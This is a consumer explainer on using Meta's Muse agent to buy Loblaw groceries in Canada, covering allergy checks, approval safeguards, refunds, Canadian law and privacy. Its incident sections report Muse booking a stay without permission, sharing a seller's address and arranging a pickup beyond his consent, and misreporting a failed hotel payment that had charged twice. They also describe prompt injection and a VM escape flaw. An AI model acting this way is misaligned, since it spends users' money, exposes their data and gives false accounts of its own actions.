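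The benefit depends on whether the shopper keeps reading labels. Suppose a parent who reads labels catches 98 percent of the products that contain cashews, and Muse catches 95 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.1 percent of these products get past both (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). If the parent starts to trust Muse and stops reading labels, 5 percent get through, two and a half times the 2 percent that the parent missed before the family had Muse. These figures are invented too, but they show how a fairly good filter can make a careful household less safe.

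Muse and the shopper will miss some of the same products, such as snacks with undeclared milk. People also become less careful when a tool is usually right, as the high approval rates for coding agents suggest. An error from Muse is harder to notice than a missing filter, because the shopper believes the products have already been checked.

Families who use Muse this way can state the allergy in the request itself, even if Muse should already have it saved. They could write, for example, "Leo is allergic to cashews. Leave out anything that contains them or may contain them, and tell me about any product without an ingredient list." Muse then doesn't have to find the right note, and the family can see where ingredient data is missing, although the data Muse does find could still be wrong.

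A parent can also test Muse before paying by asking for a pesto pasta without mentioning Leo, to see whether it accounts for his allergy without a reminder. Asking "What is Leo allergic to?" tests only whether Muse can find the note. Muse could pass the pasta test and still miss the allergy another time, so somebody still has to read the labels when the groceries arrive, even on products the family buys every week.

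## What protects the shopper's money when Muse places the order?

Muse has to ask the shopper before it buys anything, and Meta stores card numbers where Muse can use them but not see them. These safeguards help against theft and unwanted purchases but do little about mistakes in a basket the shopper has approved. The shopper will probably have to pay for those mistakes unless Loblaw agrees to a refund. Meta has also advertised purchase protections through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, but neither company has said they apply to Loblaw orders in Canada.

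### The safeguards

At checkout, Muse shows a card with one button to allow the purchase and another to deny it. PPC Land, a marketing industry news site, reports that Meta's designers insisted on fixed buttons for such steps instead of relying on conversation. The buttons avoid ambiguity, since a typed "sounds good" could refer to the recipe rather than the purchase.

A second program, the Sentinel, enforces the approval rule. It runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but separately from it, and Meta says that no action by Muse reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), the Sentinel first looks for a permission that already covers the action and asks the user only if it finds none. A permission the user gave in September can therefore allow an action in November. Purchases should be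 an exception, since Meta requires a new approval for each one.

Tapping Muse's avatar opens a log of what it has done and the permissions the user has approved. Meta calls this a complete audit trail and says it also shows what Muse plans to do next. A shopper can use it to look for old permissions that are too broad, or to find out how a strange item got into the basket. Loblaw's order confirmation and the card statement are better evidence of what order Loblaw received and what it charged.

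Muse also doesn't see passwords or payment details, even when the user types a password into Muse's browser, so it can't repeat a card number in a chat or save one in its notes about the household.

Stripe says that the shopper approves the total in the chat, and that when a shop doesn't accept Link directly, Link gives Muse a virtual card number that works only for the approved purchase. If thieves later steal the number from the shop, they can't buy anything with it. The one-time number doesn't prevent the shopper from approving the wrong groceries.

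Food sold by weight could cause problems for such a card. In the earlier pasta example, heavier chicken added $1.12 to the bill after the shopper had approved it. A card limited to the approved total would not cover the difference. Stripe could allow a small margin, but it did not mention variable totals in its announcement.

### Does Link cover a Loblaw order?

Canadian shoppers probably can't use Link to pay in Muse, based on what the companies have published. Stripe announced the service for consumers in the United States and didn't mention Canada. Link has more than 300 million users worldwide, so a Canadian may well have an account, but that doesn't mean Muse can pay with it. The announcement dates from Muse's American launch, and Stripe may have extended the service since then.

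Loblaw's checkout may not need Link. The entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code in September and found three ways to pay, according to PPC Land. Muse could type card details into a shop's web page, use a connection to the e-commerce company Shopify, or use Link. A shopper could also decline all three and pay on the shop's own website. Loblaw's connector came two months later and may use another method.

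The protections are also narrower than they sound. Meta listed free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops, no-fee returns and a return guarantee, but only on "eligible purchases". Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), the terms in force since 8 September, describes these as benefits Stripe may offer at its "sole discretion".

PPC Land found a help page with limits in British pounds: £500 per claim for damage, loss or theft, £500 for price drops, £250 for no-fee returns and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. These limits may not apply to American purchases, let alone Canadian ones. The page also had a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. The insurer Cover Genius decides whether a claim qualifies.

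Neither Meta nor Stripe has said whether groceries are eligible. Purchase insurance often excludes perishable goods, so a shopper may not be covered for bruised fruit or warm yogurt. If Link appears at a Loblaw checkout, its Canadian terms are the ones to check for any mention of "perishable" or "food".

### What has gone wrong so far

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), published the day Loblaw joined Muse, draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. It describes both invented information about purchases and messages about orders that the employees had not placed. Constantin (2026) reports in *An extreme privacy violation* that one employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Some employees also feared that Muse was exposing other people's data.

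Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and that it had fixed them. Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that a member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it appeared to be making things up in response. A Meta spokesperson added that employees test unreleased versions of Muse and that their feedback helps the company build safeguards.

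That explanation fits the messages about orders nobody had placed. A false message costs the shopper nothing by itself, but a shopper who believes it might cancel a real order or place one twice. The explanation doesn't account for the Airbnb stay if Muse really booked it. One employee's account isn't enough to tell whether Muse skipped the approval or the employee gave it without realizing. The posts also aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because Meta hasn't published how many tasks its employees gave Muse.

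An earlier case in Toronto shows how a permission can cover more than the user intended. In late September, Matt Robb was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb found out only after the buyer had come to the building. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb had a standing setting for Marketplace messages and expected Muse to ask again before a visit.

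David Singleton, a Meta vice president, replied that the company had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. He was still investigating Robb's case. Both sides could be right if Robb allowed Muse to answer messages and Muse took that permission to cover an invitation to the building.

Grocery shoppers may give equally open instructions, such as "keep us stocked with coffee". Under Meta's rule for purchases, Muse should still ask before each order. Including the limit in the instruction is safer, for example "add coffee to the basket when we run low, but don't order it".

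Muse has reportedly made mistakes with payments too. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a reporter's test for The Information, describes how Muse tried to book two nights at a California hotel. Muse reported that the payment had failed, although the money had left the card. It had made two bookings, and hotel staff cancelled one to spare the reporter another $408 plus taxes.

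If Muse reports that a payment to Loblaw has failed, the shopper should check the card account and look for an order confirmation before telling Muse to try again. This precaution is based on a machine-written summary, which is weak evidence, but it takes only a minute.

### Approving forty items at once

Suppose a shopper asks for six apples and Muse puts six kilograms in the basket. At an invented price of $5.00 per kilogram, six 180 g apples cost $5.40 and six kilograms cost $30.00, so the mistake adds $24.60.

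The total almost doubles on an order that should have cost $25, and most people would notice. On a $200 weekly shop it rises by about 12 percent, which the shopper could put down to buying more meat that week. The only other sign is the line for the apples, which reads "6 kg" where the shopper expects "6". That line is one of forty, and the shopper may be reading them on a phone while making supper.

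Research on other kinds of choices suggests that many people would miss it. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or between two teas, then secretly swapped the samples and asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, although they had chosen only moments earlier. With Muse, shoppers would be checking choices they hadn't made themselves.

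People read even less when the text is long and dull. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A grocery basket is shorter and matters more to the person who will eat the food, so far more people will read it. Neither study tested people on a basket that an AI agent had filled.

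More approval requests wouldn't necessarily help, because they would add to the approval fatigue already seen with coding agents. PPC Land reports that this is why Meta's designers made Muse stop only before actions that are hard to undo.

A better approach is for the shopper to ask Muse, before approving the order, to list the five most expensive lines, with their units, and anything the household hasn't bought before. A line like "apples, 6 kg, $30.00" is hard to miss in a list that short, though the list could also be wrong because it comes from the same agent that made the mistake.

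### Who pays for six kilograms of apples?

If nobody notices the mistake, about 33 apples arrive on Saturday. Who should pay the extra $24.60 depends mainly on where "six" became "six kilograms".

| What happened | Who probably pays | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| The order was for six apples, but an employee packed six kilograms | Loblaw | Loblaw customer service, with the order confirmation |
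| Loblaw's product data listed single apples, but its system counted kilograms | Loblaw | Loblaw, with a picture of the listing if there is one |
| Muse ordered six kilograms and the shopper approved the basket | The shopper, unless Loblaw makes an exception | Loblaw |
| Muse placed the order without approval | Disputed, but the shopper has a good argument | Loblaw, then Meta and the card issuer |

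These are likely outcomes, not published rules. The most difficult case for the shopper is a fairly ordinary one, where Muse misunderstands the request and the shopper approves the order.

#### Loblaw, Meta and Stripe

The Loblaw release that Les News Eco carried contains no refund terms for Muse orders, so Loblaw's usual policy for online groceries is the best guide. Grocers generally refund food that is missing, damaged or spoiled. These apples are in perfect condition and match the order, so a refund would be a favour. Loblaw has some reason to grant one because it wants people to try a new way of shopping. It may not want the fruit back, because a shop can't easily resell food from someone's kitchen.

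The shopper has a better chance of fixing a mistake before anyone packs the order. Online grocers commonly let customers change or cancel an order up to a certain time, and correcting "6 kg" before that cutoff costs nobody anything. Loblaw's confirmation is worth reading when it arrives because it lets the shopper check the basket using a source other than Muse.

In its launch post, Meta doesn't offer to pay for Muse's mistakes. Terms of use for consumer software usually make users responsible for what they approve and limit what the company owes them, although provincial consumer law can override some terms. A shopper should check whether Muse's terms do the same before expecting money from Meta.

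The British version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes the user responsible for purchases and leaves quality, returns and most refunds to the seller. Even if the shopper paid for the apples through Link, Stripe would probably send them back to Loblaw. Of the advertised protections, only no-fee returns might apply, and only if they cover fresh fruit.

#### Disputing the card payment

Card issuers can reverse a payment through a dispute, or chargeback. This works best when a shop charges twice, the goods never arrive, or the cardholder didn't authorize the payment. Canadian federal rules generally limit a customer's loss from unauthorized use of a bank's credit card to $50, unless the customer was grossly negligent.

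The shopper would have a weak case for disputing the apple charge, because they authorized $30.00 for six kilograms and received that amount. The card issuer has no reason to care that Muse misunderstood an earlier message. A double charge like the one in the hotel test would be much easier to dispute.

The customer would also have a stronger case if Muse made a purchase with no approval at all, as the Meta employee described. The issuer might still reply that the customer had let Muse use the card. The rules on unauthorized payments fit purchases by thieves and strangers better than purchases by software that the cardholder set up. A screenshot of Meta's promise to ask before every purchase or a log showing no approval would help the customer.

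#### Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act

Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 sets rules for automated contracts. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other electronic means, that starts or responds to an act at least partly without a person reviewing it at the time. Muse fits this definition while it fills the basket. It is less clear whether Muse fits when it places the order, because the shopper reviews the purchase and a court might treat it as the shopper's own act.

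Section 20 allows a contract to arise between a person and an electronic agent, or between two electronic agents. This fits a buyer's agent as well as a seller's. Here it mostly helps Loblaw, because the shopper can't avoid paying by arguing that two computers made the deal.

Section 21 can release a person from a mistaken order, but it applies only when an individual deals with "another person's electronic agent". It has four conditions:

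- The individual made a material error in the information used in the transaction.
- The other side's electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- The individual told the other side promptly after discovering it.
- If goods arrived, the individual returned them or dealt with them as the seller instructed, and did not benefit materially from them.

This would suit someone who types "6" on Loblaw's own website, doesn't realize that the box counts kilograms, and gets no chance to review the order. It fits the Muse order badly because Muse made the original error and the approval card gave the shopper a chance to correct it. The shopper could still argue that approving the basket was an error too.

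The shopper might argue that the card came from Muse and that Loblaw's own system offered no such opportunity. Lawmakers in 2000 probably weren't thinking of a buyer's agent between the customer and the shop, so a court would have to decide how the section applies. Either way, a family that has already made the apples into sauce would have trouble meeting the last condition.

General contract law gives the shopper a little more help. A seller usually can't enforce an order if it knew, or clearly should have known, that the buyer had made a mistake about the terms. An order for 60 kg of apples from a household that normally buys six apples might look like a mistake, but an order for 6 kg wouldn't, because some people buy that much for baking.

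#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

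Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about $812, including interest and fees.

The decision fits cases where the assistant acts for the seller. It would help a shopper if an assistant on Loblaw's own website had described the apples as single fruit when the shop sold them by the kilogram. But Muse is Meta's product, and the shopper uses it to buy from Loblaw, so the decision gives them little help in making Loblaw pay for Muse's misunderstanding unless the wrong information came from Loblaw's catalogue.

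The Moffatt decision might help a shopper with a claim against Meta. If Muse wrote "I've added six apples for $5.40" and then ordered six kilograms, the shopper would have relied on false information from a company's AI system, much as Moffatt did. The claim would still be uncertain because Meta didn't sell the apples, its terms may limit what it owes, and the approval card may have shown the correct weight and price. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts, including those in Ontario.

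Few people will take this question to court over $24.60, since filing a claim in Ontario's Small Claims Court costs more than that. The shopper will do better to keep the 27 extra apples in the bag and contact Loblaw the same day with the order number and a screenshot of the request for six.

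## What happens to the shopper's data?

An order through Muse gives information about the household to Meta, Loblaw and the company that handles the payment. Meta probably learns the most, because shoppers tell Muse what their family eats and why. Meta has promised to keep those conversations out of its advertising systems, but it still has the technical means to read them. It may also use them to train its AI models unless the shopper opts out. Loblaw did not mention data in the version of its announcement published by Les News Eco.

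### Who learns what from one order

Suppose Leo's parent writes to Muse, "Pasta for six on Saturday, delivered after four. Remember that Leo can't have cashews." The message contains a child's name and allergy, the number of people at dinner, and a time when somebody will be home. Muse needs most of this to plan the meal. Loblaw can fill the order with only a list of products, an address, a delivery time, and a contact name and phone number for the driver to use.

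As before, "documented" entries in the table come from Meta or Loblaw, and "inferred" ones from how online shopping usually works.

| Information | Meta | Loblaw | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes (documented) | Probably only the searches and commands that Muse sends (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Basket | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | The total, but probably not the products (inferred) |
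| Home address | Yes, if the shopper gives it to Muse (inferred) | Yes, for a delivery (inferred) | Perhaps a billing address (inferred) |
| Allergy | Yes, if the shopper mentions it (documented) | Unknown | Probably not (inferred) |
| Card details | In secure storage that Muse can't read (documented) | A real or one-time card number (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| PC Optimum account | Unknown | Yes, if the order is linked to it (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |

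Whether Loblaw learns about the allergy depends on how Muse checks the products. If Muse sends the connector a search for "pesto without tree nuts", Loblaw can tell that somebody in the household may avoid nuts. If Muse fetches the ingredients of every pesto and rules out the unsafe ones itself, Loblaw sees only a search for pesto. Neither company has said which method Muse uses.

Loblaw may be able to guess some allergies from a household's purchases anyway, and this was true before Muse existed. A household that buys dairy-free cheese and oat milk every week, for example, probably has a reason to avoid dairy. A loyalty account makes such guesses easier because it connects purchases made months apart and at different banners.

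Loblaw also hasn't said whether shoppers can link PC Optimum to Muse. If they can, Muse might have access to their points, personal offers and past orders. Past orders would help it find "the usual milk", but they would also give Meta a long record of the family's groceries. Linked accounts could also attract thieves, who in 2017 took points from some accounts in PC Plus, a forerunner of PC Optimum. Loblaw told members to change their passwords after that theft. Using a password not used elsewhere would make a linked account safer.

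The payment company learns the least about what the shopper buys. A card issuer normally sees the shop, the date and the amount, but not the items. If Link becomes available for Loblaw orders, Stripe would also know that an AI agent made the purchase, because Stripe would issue the card number used for it.

### What Meta has promised

Meta made its main privacy commitments in the September launch post, before Loblaw joined. They are broad, and the exact wording matters.

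Meta says it stores the user's data and the logins for connected services in the Muse Secure VM. According to Sheasha, Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM when necessary for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (information about how the software is performing). To plan Saturday's dinner, the model has to receive the parent's message and, if the memory works, the note about Leo. Separate models also check what goes to and from the main one for attacks and dangerous requests.

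Meta promises not to pass users' conversations with Muse, or anything stored in their VMs, to its ad systems. This is stricter than its policy for its ordinary chatbot, Meta AI. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with that chatbot to personalize ads in most countries.

The promise covers what Muse shares, but Meta could also learn about the order from Loblaw. Many shops send Meta their sales records, with customers' email addresses in coded form, so that Meta can match them to Facebook accounts and work out whether an ad led to a purchase. Home Depot's Canadian business did this with emailed receipts until October 2022. Loblaw hasn't said whether it sends Meta records of Muse orders for advertising.

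Meta also promised only to keep the data out of its ad systems, so it can still use the data for other purposes, including training. People can "opt out of their interactions being used to train Meta's AI models", so Meta uses the interactions unless they do. It is best to opt out before telling Muse about anyone's health, since a company can't easily remove one family's conversations from a model it has already trained. Meta doesn't say in the post whether opting out also covers earlier conversations.

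In October, TIME also found instructions for Muse to share anonymized insights across its system. For groceries, an insight might be harmless, such as a better way to search for pasta. But removing a name doesn't always make a person anonymous. "A boy in a small town who is allergic to cashews, sesame and mustard" may describe only one child. The launch post doesn't say whether the training opt-out stops this sharing.

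Users can limit what Muse may do and change those limits later. Axios reported that a permission can apply to one task, service or transaction, or to a set period. A shopper could in principle connect Loblaw for the week of a family dinner and disconnect it afterwards. Disconnecting stops Muse from using the account, but it doesn't delete an address that Loblaw already has. Loblaw will also keep some record of the order, at least for refunds and accounting.

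Muse's privacy terms are a better guide to exceptions than the launch post, which is a summary. Phrases such as "improve our products", "service providers" and "legal requests" usually mark where a company allows itself to use or pass on data for purposes beyond the task. The terms should also give retention periods, which the launch post leaves out.

### Secure VM and Confidential VM

A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software, and one large server can run many of them. Keeping them separate stops a stranger's Muse from opening the notes about Leo and limits the damage if an attacker takes over one person's agent.

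According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton told Wired that Meta technically could look inside a user's Secure VM, but that its policies don't allow it. The shopper's privacy therefore depends on Meta keeping those policies in place and following them. A court could also order Meta to hand over data that it can read.

Meta has promised a stronger version, the Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts everything in the machine with a key that only the user holds. The hard part is that a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Singleton said that each Confidential VM will run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the computer's hardware. Systems of this kind generally work in three steps:

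1. The processor keeps the machine's memory encrypted while programs run, so somebody with control of the server sees only scrambled data.
2. It produces a signed "measurement", a sort of fingerprint of the software inside.
3. The user's phone compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software, and sends the key only if they match.

Meta has already built something similar for WhatsApp, called Private Inference, which lets AI summarize encrypted messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and described the results in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The audit found several flaws that compromised privacy, all of which Meta patched. Some flaws of this kind occur when the fingerprint leaves out a file that affects the software. If a settings file can change how the software behaves but isn't included in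 the fingerprint, someone could alter the file and the phone's check would still pass.

The audit is a good reason to be cautious about the Confidential VM, but to Meta's credit, it let outsiders look for problems and the results are public. A similar audit of the Confidential VM would be more useful than another promise, and it should cover the language model too. If the model runs on other computers, as it does with the Secure VM, Meta could read the messages there unless those computers have the same protection.

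| Who might see the data? | Secure VM | Confidential VM, as promised |
|---|---|---|
| Another Muse user | The separation should prevent it | The separation should prevent it |
| Meta | Its policy forbids it, but it has the means | The encryption should prevent it |
| Somebody who controls the shopper's phone | Possible | Possible |
| Loblaw | Sees the order | Sees the order |

In September, Meta said that the Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". There was no sign of a release in Canada or elsewhere by early December, so shoppers probably still have the Secure VM. The Confidential VM would offer stronger protection, but if nobody else holds the key, a person who loses it could lose everything Muse has saved, unless Meta finds a safe way to recover it.

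Encryption can protect a WhatsApp message on its way to Muse, but Muse has to read the message when it arrives. People who use Muse through WhatsApp may expect more protection than this, because WhatsApp is known for encrypted chats.

### What worries the experts

By the end of September, privacy had become a common complaint about Muse in Canada too, as Global News' *Meta’s AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* shows. Some critics don't trust Meta. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), would not give the company this much access to personal information because of its record on protecting user data.

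Patrick Wardle, who co-founded the Apple security nonprofit Objective-See, warns that malicious software on a user's device could quietly exploit the wide access an agent needs to be useful. He advises people not to install Muse. For a household that connects only Loblaw, an intruder could perhaps read the shopping history and address. If Muse also has access to email, the intruder might get into far more, including password resets for other accounts.

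Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pointed to the secure store for passwords and cards, and to the coming version that even Meta can't access. The Confidential VM would address much of Jarrow's concern if it works as promised, but not Wardle's, because software that has taken over a phone can use Muse just as the owner does. The best protection against such software is to keep the phone updated and connect few services to Muse.

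The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to calling Muse an "agent". In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, EPIC's Calli Schroeder warns that the word may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. A lawyer or an estate agent has such duties to clients and can get into trouble for passing on their secrets. Muse has only the instructions and limits that Meta gives it. EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy laws and openly criticises Meta, but this point doesn't depend on one's view of the company.

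### Reported flaws

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that a flaw in Muse could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. In a "VM escape", a user or program breaks out of its virtual machine and into the systems around it, which the Secure VM is supposed to prevent. Meta found and fixed the flaw just before the public could use Muse, so the report is not evidence of a leak.

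Meta employees' later fears about exposed data are harder to judge. According to Reuters, they suspected that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts. Meta explained many of the incidents as hallucinations, which would mean that no data had leaked in those cases. A shopper can't easily tell an invented message about a stranger's order from a real one, but a real name, address or order number belonging to somebody else would be strong evidence of a leak. A shopper who sees one should take a screenshot, report it to Meta and not share the details with anyone else.

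Muse can also reveal information it is allowed to have. Matt Robb, the Toronto keyboard seller, had given Muse his address as a pickup location. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports that Robb said he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, tested it with friends, and saw Muse share it again. The account is second-hand and Meta disputes the general pattern, but it suggests that shoppers shouldn't rely on an instruction in the chat to keep an address private. If Muse has a shopper's home address for grocery deliveries, it is safer to require approval before Muse replies to strangers on Marketplace.

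An outsider may also try to trick Muse through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email in the hope that Muse will follow them as if they came from the user. For example, an email that looks like a recipe newsletter might contain an instruction to send the household's address to the attacker. Sheasha wrote that Meta designed Muse assuming such attacks will sometimes succeed, which is why Muse can't override the Sentinel or see real passwords. Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for other valid reports. The size of these rewards suggests that Meta takes the risk seriously and doesn't consider it solved.

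### Canadian privacy law

#### Consent under PIPEDA

The main federal law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000, or PIPEDA. It covers businesses that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have similar laws, but PIPEDA generally applies when data crosses a provincial or national border, as it probably does with Muse.

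A business needs meaningful consent, which means people must be able to understand what they are agreeing to and the possible consequences. The more sensitive the information, the clearer the consent has to be. Health information is almost always sensitive, so Leo's allergy probably requires express consent (a clear yes), while the brand of pasta he likes usually wouldn't.

By typing the allergy into a grocery request, the parent clearly agrees to let Muse use it to choose groceries, but it is much less clear that they agree to its use in training. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who enforces the law, says businesses generally need express consent for sensitive information and for uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect. A setting the parent has never opened is weak evidence of express consent. Meta could reply that users agree when they sign up, or that it removes identifying details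 before training. The answer would depend on what the sign-up screens show.

The Home Depot case is the closest Canadian precedent for a shop sharing purchase data with Meta. Home Depot argued that customers had given implied consent through its privacy statement. In 2023 the Commissioner rejected this argument because people who ask for an emailed receipt have no reason to expect Meta to receive details of their purchase. Loblaw's situation differs when Meta's agent places the order, since the shopper knows that Meta is involved. But the shopper would have the same reason to be surprised if Loblaw later sent details of the sale to Meta's advertising business.

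Guests are a harder case because a friend whose coeliac disease the parent mentions to Muse hasn't agreed to anything. PIPEDA exempts the parent, who is acting for personal reasons, but not Meta. In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal found that Facebook had broken the law by letting an outside app collect data about its users' friends, who had no real chance to consent. Facebook asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal. That case differs from this one because Muse keeps the friend's details to help the person who supplied them. A shopper can avoid the consent question by writing "one guest can't have gluten" without naming the guest.

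#### Quebec's Law 25

Quebec passed stricter rules, known as Law 25, in 2021 and phased them in over three years. Businesses must ask for consent in clear and simple language and for specific purposes, and they need express consent to use sensitive information for a new purpose. They must also tell people when they use technology that can profile them.

Quebec requires businesses to set a product's privacy settings to the highest level of confidentiality by default. Leaving Muse's training setting on until the user turns it off seems hard to reconcile with that rule. Meta may have a different default for Quebec, or may argue that the rule doesn't cover this setting. Shoppers at Maxi or Provigo can check the setting themselves.

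Quebec's privacy law allows much larger fines than the federal law, PIPEDA. In Quebec, the most serious offences can bring a fine of up to C$25 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meta's 2024 revenue was about US$165 billion, so the maximum would be about US$6.6 billion, though nothing suggests a fine near that size. The federal Commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but has to go to court to force a company to make them. PIPEDA fines go up to C$100,000 and apply only to a few offences, such as knowingly failing to report a serious data breach.

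Bill C-27 would have replaced PIPEDA with a tougher law that included large fines, but it died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025. The federal government has since promised another bill. PIPEDA applies until a new law takes effect.

#### Asking the companies

After Loblaw admitted to taking part in a scheme to fix bread prices, it offered customers a $25 gift card and asked some of them for identification. The Commissioner found in 2019 that it had collected more information than it needed. The case was minor, but the same principle applies to Muse. Loblaw shouldn't collect information about a child's allergy through the connector if it can fill the order without it.

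Shoppers can ask the companies for the missing details themselves. Under PIPEDA, anyone can ask a business what personal information it holds about them, how it has used it and to whom it has disclosed it. The business normally has 30 days to answer, at little or no cost to the person asking. After a first order, Leo's parent could ask Loblaw, "What did you receive from Muse with this order, and have you sent any of it to Meta or anyone else?" The parent could also ask Meta what it keeps outside the files they can already open in Muse. If either company doesn't answer, the parent can complain to the Commissioner for free.

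## Why does Loblaw sell through other companies' AI, and is it working?

Loblaw sells through other companies' AI because people have started using it to plan meals, and Loblaw wants its products available when they do. Muse is the third outside assistant it has joined in 2026, after ChatGPT and Google's. There is no public evidence yet that these channels bring in many orders. Loblaw hasn't published sales for any of them, and its latest results cover a period before Muse launched at its stores.

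### Loblaw's AI deals in 2026

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it would let other companies put apps inside ChatGPT. Steinberg told The Canadian Press that Loblaw began building one as soon as it found out. Shoppers could use the app on 12 February 2026, the day Loblaw announced it, though Sagan (2026), in *Loblaw to let ChatGPT order your groceries*, reported that it was still a beta (test) version. Shoppers can fill a basket inside ChatGPT, but to pay they go to the PC Express app or, as Castanet reported, to the store's website. Steinberg's remark, relayed by Sagan, that people could shop ChatGPT's suggestions without leaving it is therefore true only of filling the basket.

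The Google deal took much longer to reach shoppers. On 19 February, Loblaw announced that it would "soon" sell health, beauty and clothing products in Google's Gemini app and in AI Mode, Google Search's conversational mode (Retail IT Insights, *Loblaw Accelerates The Adoption Of AI-Driven Digital Commerce In Canada*, 2026). The Canadian Press first reported that the deal included food, so some readers expected groceries too. BNN Bloomberg's *Loblaw partners with Google to allow customers to shop through AI Mode* (2026) is the corrected story.

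Google opened its direct checkout in Canada on 4 November, more than eight months after Loblaw's announcement. *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026) lists Loblaw's Shoppers Drug Mart among the first shops, along with lululemon, the department store Simons and some merchants that use Shopify. Loblaw's clothing brand, Joe Fresh, isn't on the list, so it may be added later. In February, Loblaw had called itself the first large retailer to sell directly through AI Mode in Canada, but it started on the same day as the others.

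Between these two dates, on 4 May, Loblaw (2026) announced a partnership with Shakudo, a Canadian software company. Loblaw's engineers use Shakudo's platform to build and run the company's own AI applications. Shakudo says its software runs on a customer's own systems, so the data stays there. The platform could one day support a Loblaw shopping assistant, but Loblaw announced no new product for shoppers.

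| Deal | Announced | Open to shoppers | Products | Where the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 12 February | 12 February, in beta | Groceries | PC Express or the store's website |
| Google's Gemini and AI Mode | 19 February | 4 November, starting with Shoppers Drug Mart | Health and beauty, with clothing promised | In Google's assistant |
| Shakudo | 4 May | Not a shopping service | None | Not applicable |
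| Muse | 18 November | 18 November | Loblaw's catalogue at participating banners | In Muse |

The main change for groceries over the year is that shoppers no longer have to go to Loblaw to pay. Loblaw hasn't explained why it accepted this, but a likely reason is that shoppers may give up each time they have to switch apps.

### What a commerce protocol does

A shop that wants to sell through several AI assistants has to exchange information with each of them about its products, what the basket costs and how the customer will pay. Without a common standard, each pair of companies has to build its own link, so five assistants and 20 shops would need up to 100 links. A commerce protocol is a shared technical standard for exchanging this information. With one, each company builds its side once, for a total of 25 implementations.

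Google launched its version, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), on 11 January 2026. *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes it as a common language for every stage of shopping, from finding a product to getting help after the sale. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. UCP works alongside the more general Model Context Protocol.

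For someone buying shampoo from Shoppers Drug Mart in Gemini, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The shop publishes a file that lists what its systems can do, such as take an order or accept a certain kind of payment.
2. Gemini reads the file, so it knows which requests the shop can handle.
3. The shopper picks a shampoo. Gemini opens a checkout with the shop's system, which sends back the price, tax and delivery options.
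4. The shopper approves the purchase. Google passes on the payment details, and the shop takes the payment and confirms the order.

Shoppers Drug Mart remains the "seller of record", meaning customers buy from it, not from Google. A customer who receives the wrong shampoo should therefore go to Shoppers.

OpenAI and Stripe had published their own standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, on 29 September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. The protocol works in a similar way. ChatGPT sends the order, the shop works out the total, and the payment company supplies a token that replaces the card number for that purchase. Loblaw's ChatGPT app doesn't need this kind of checkout because its customers pay in PC Express.

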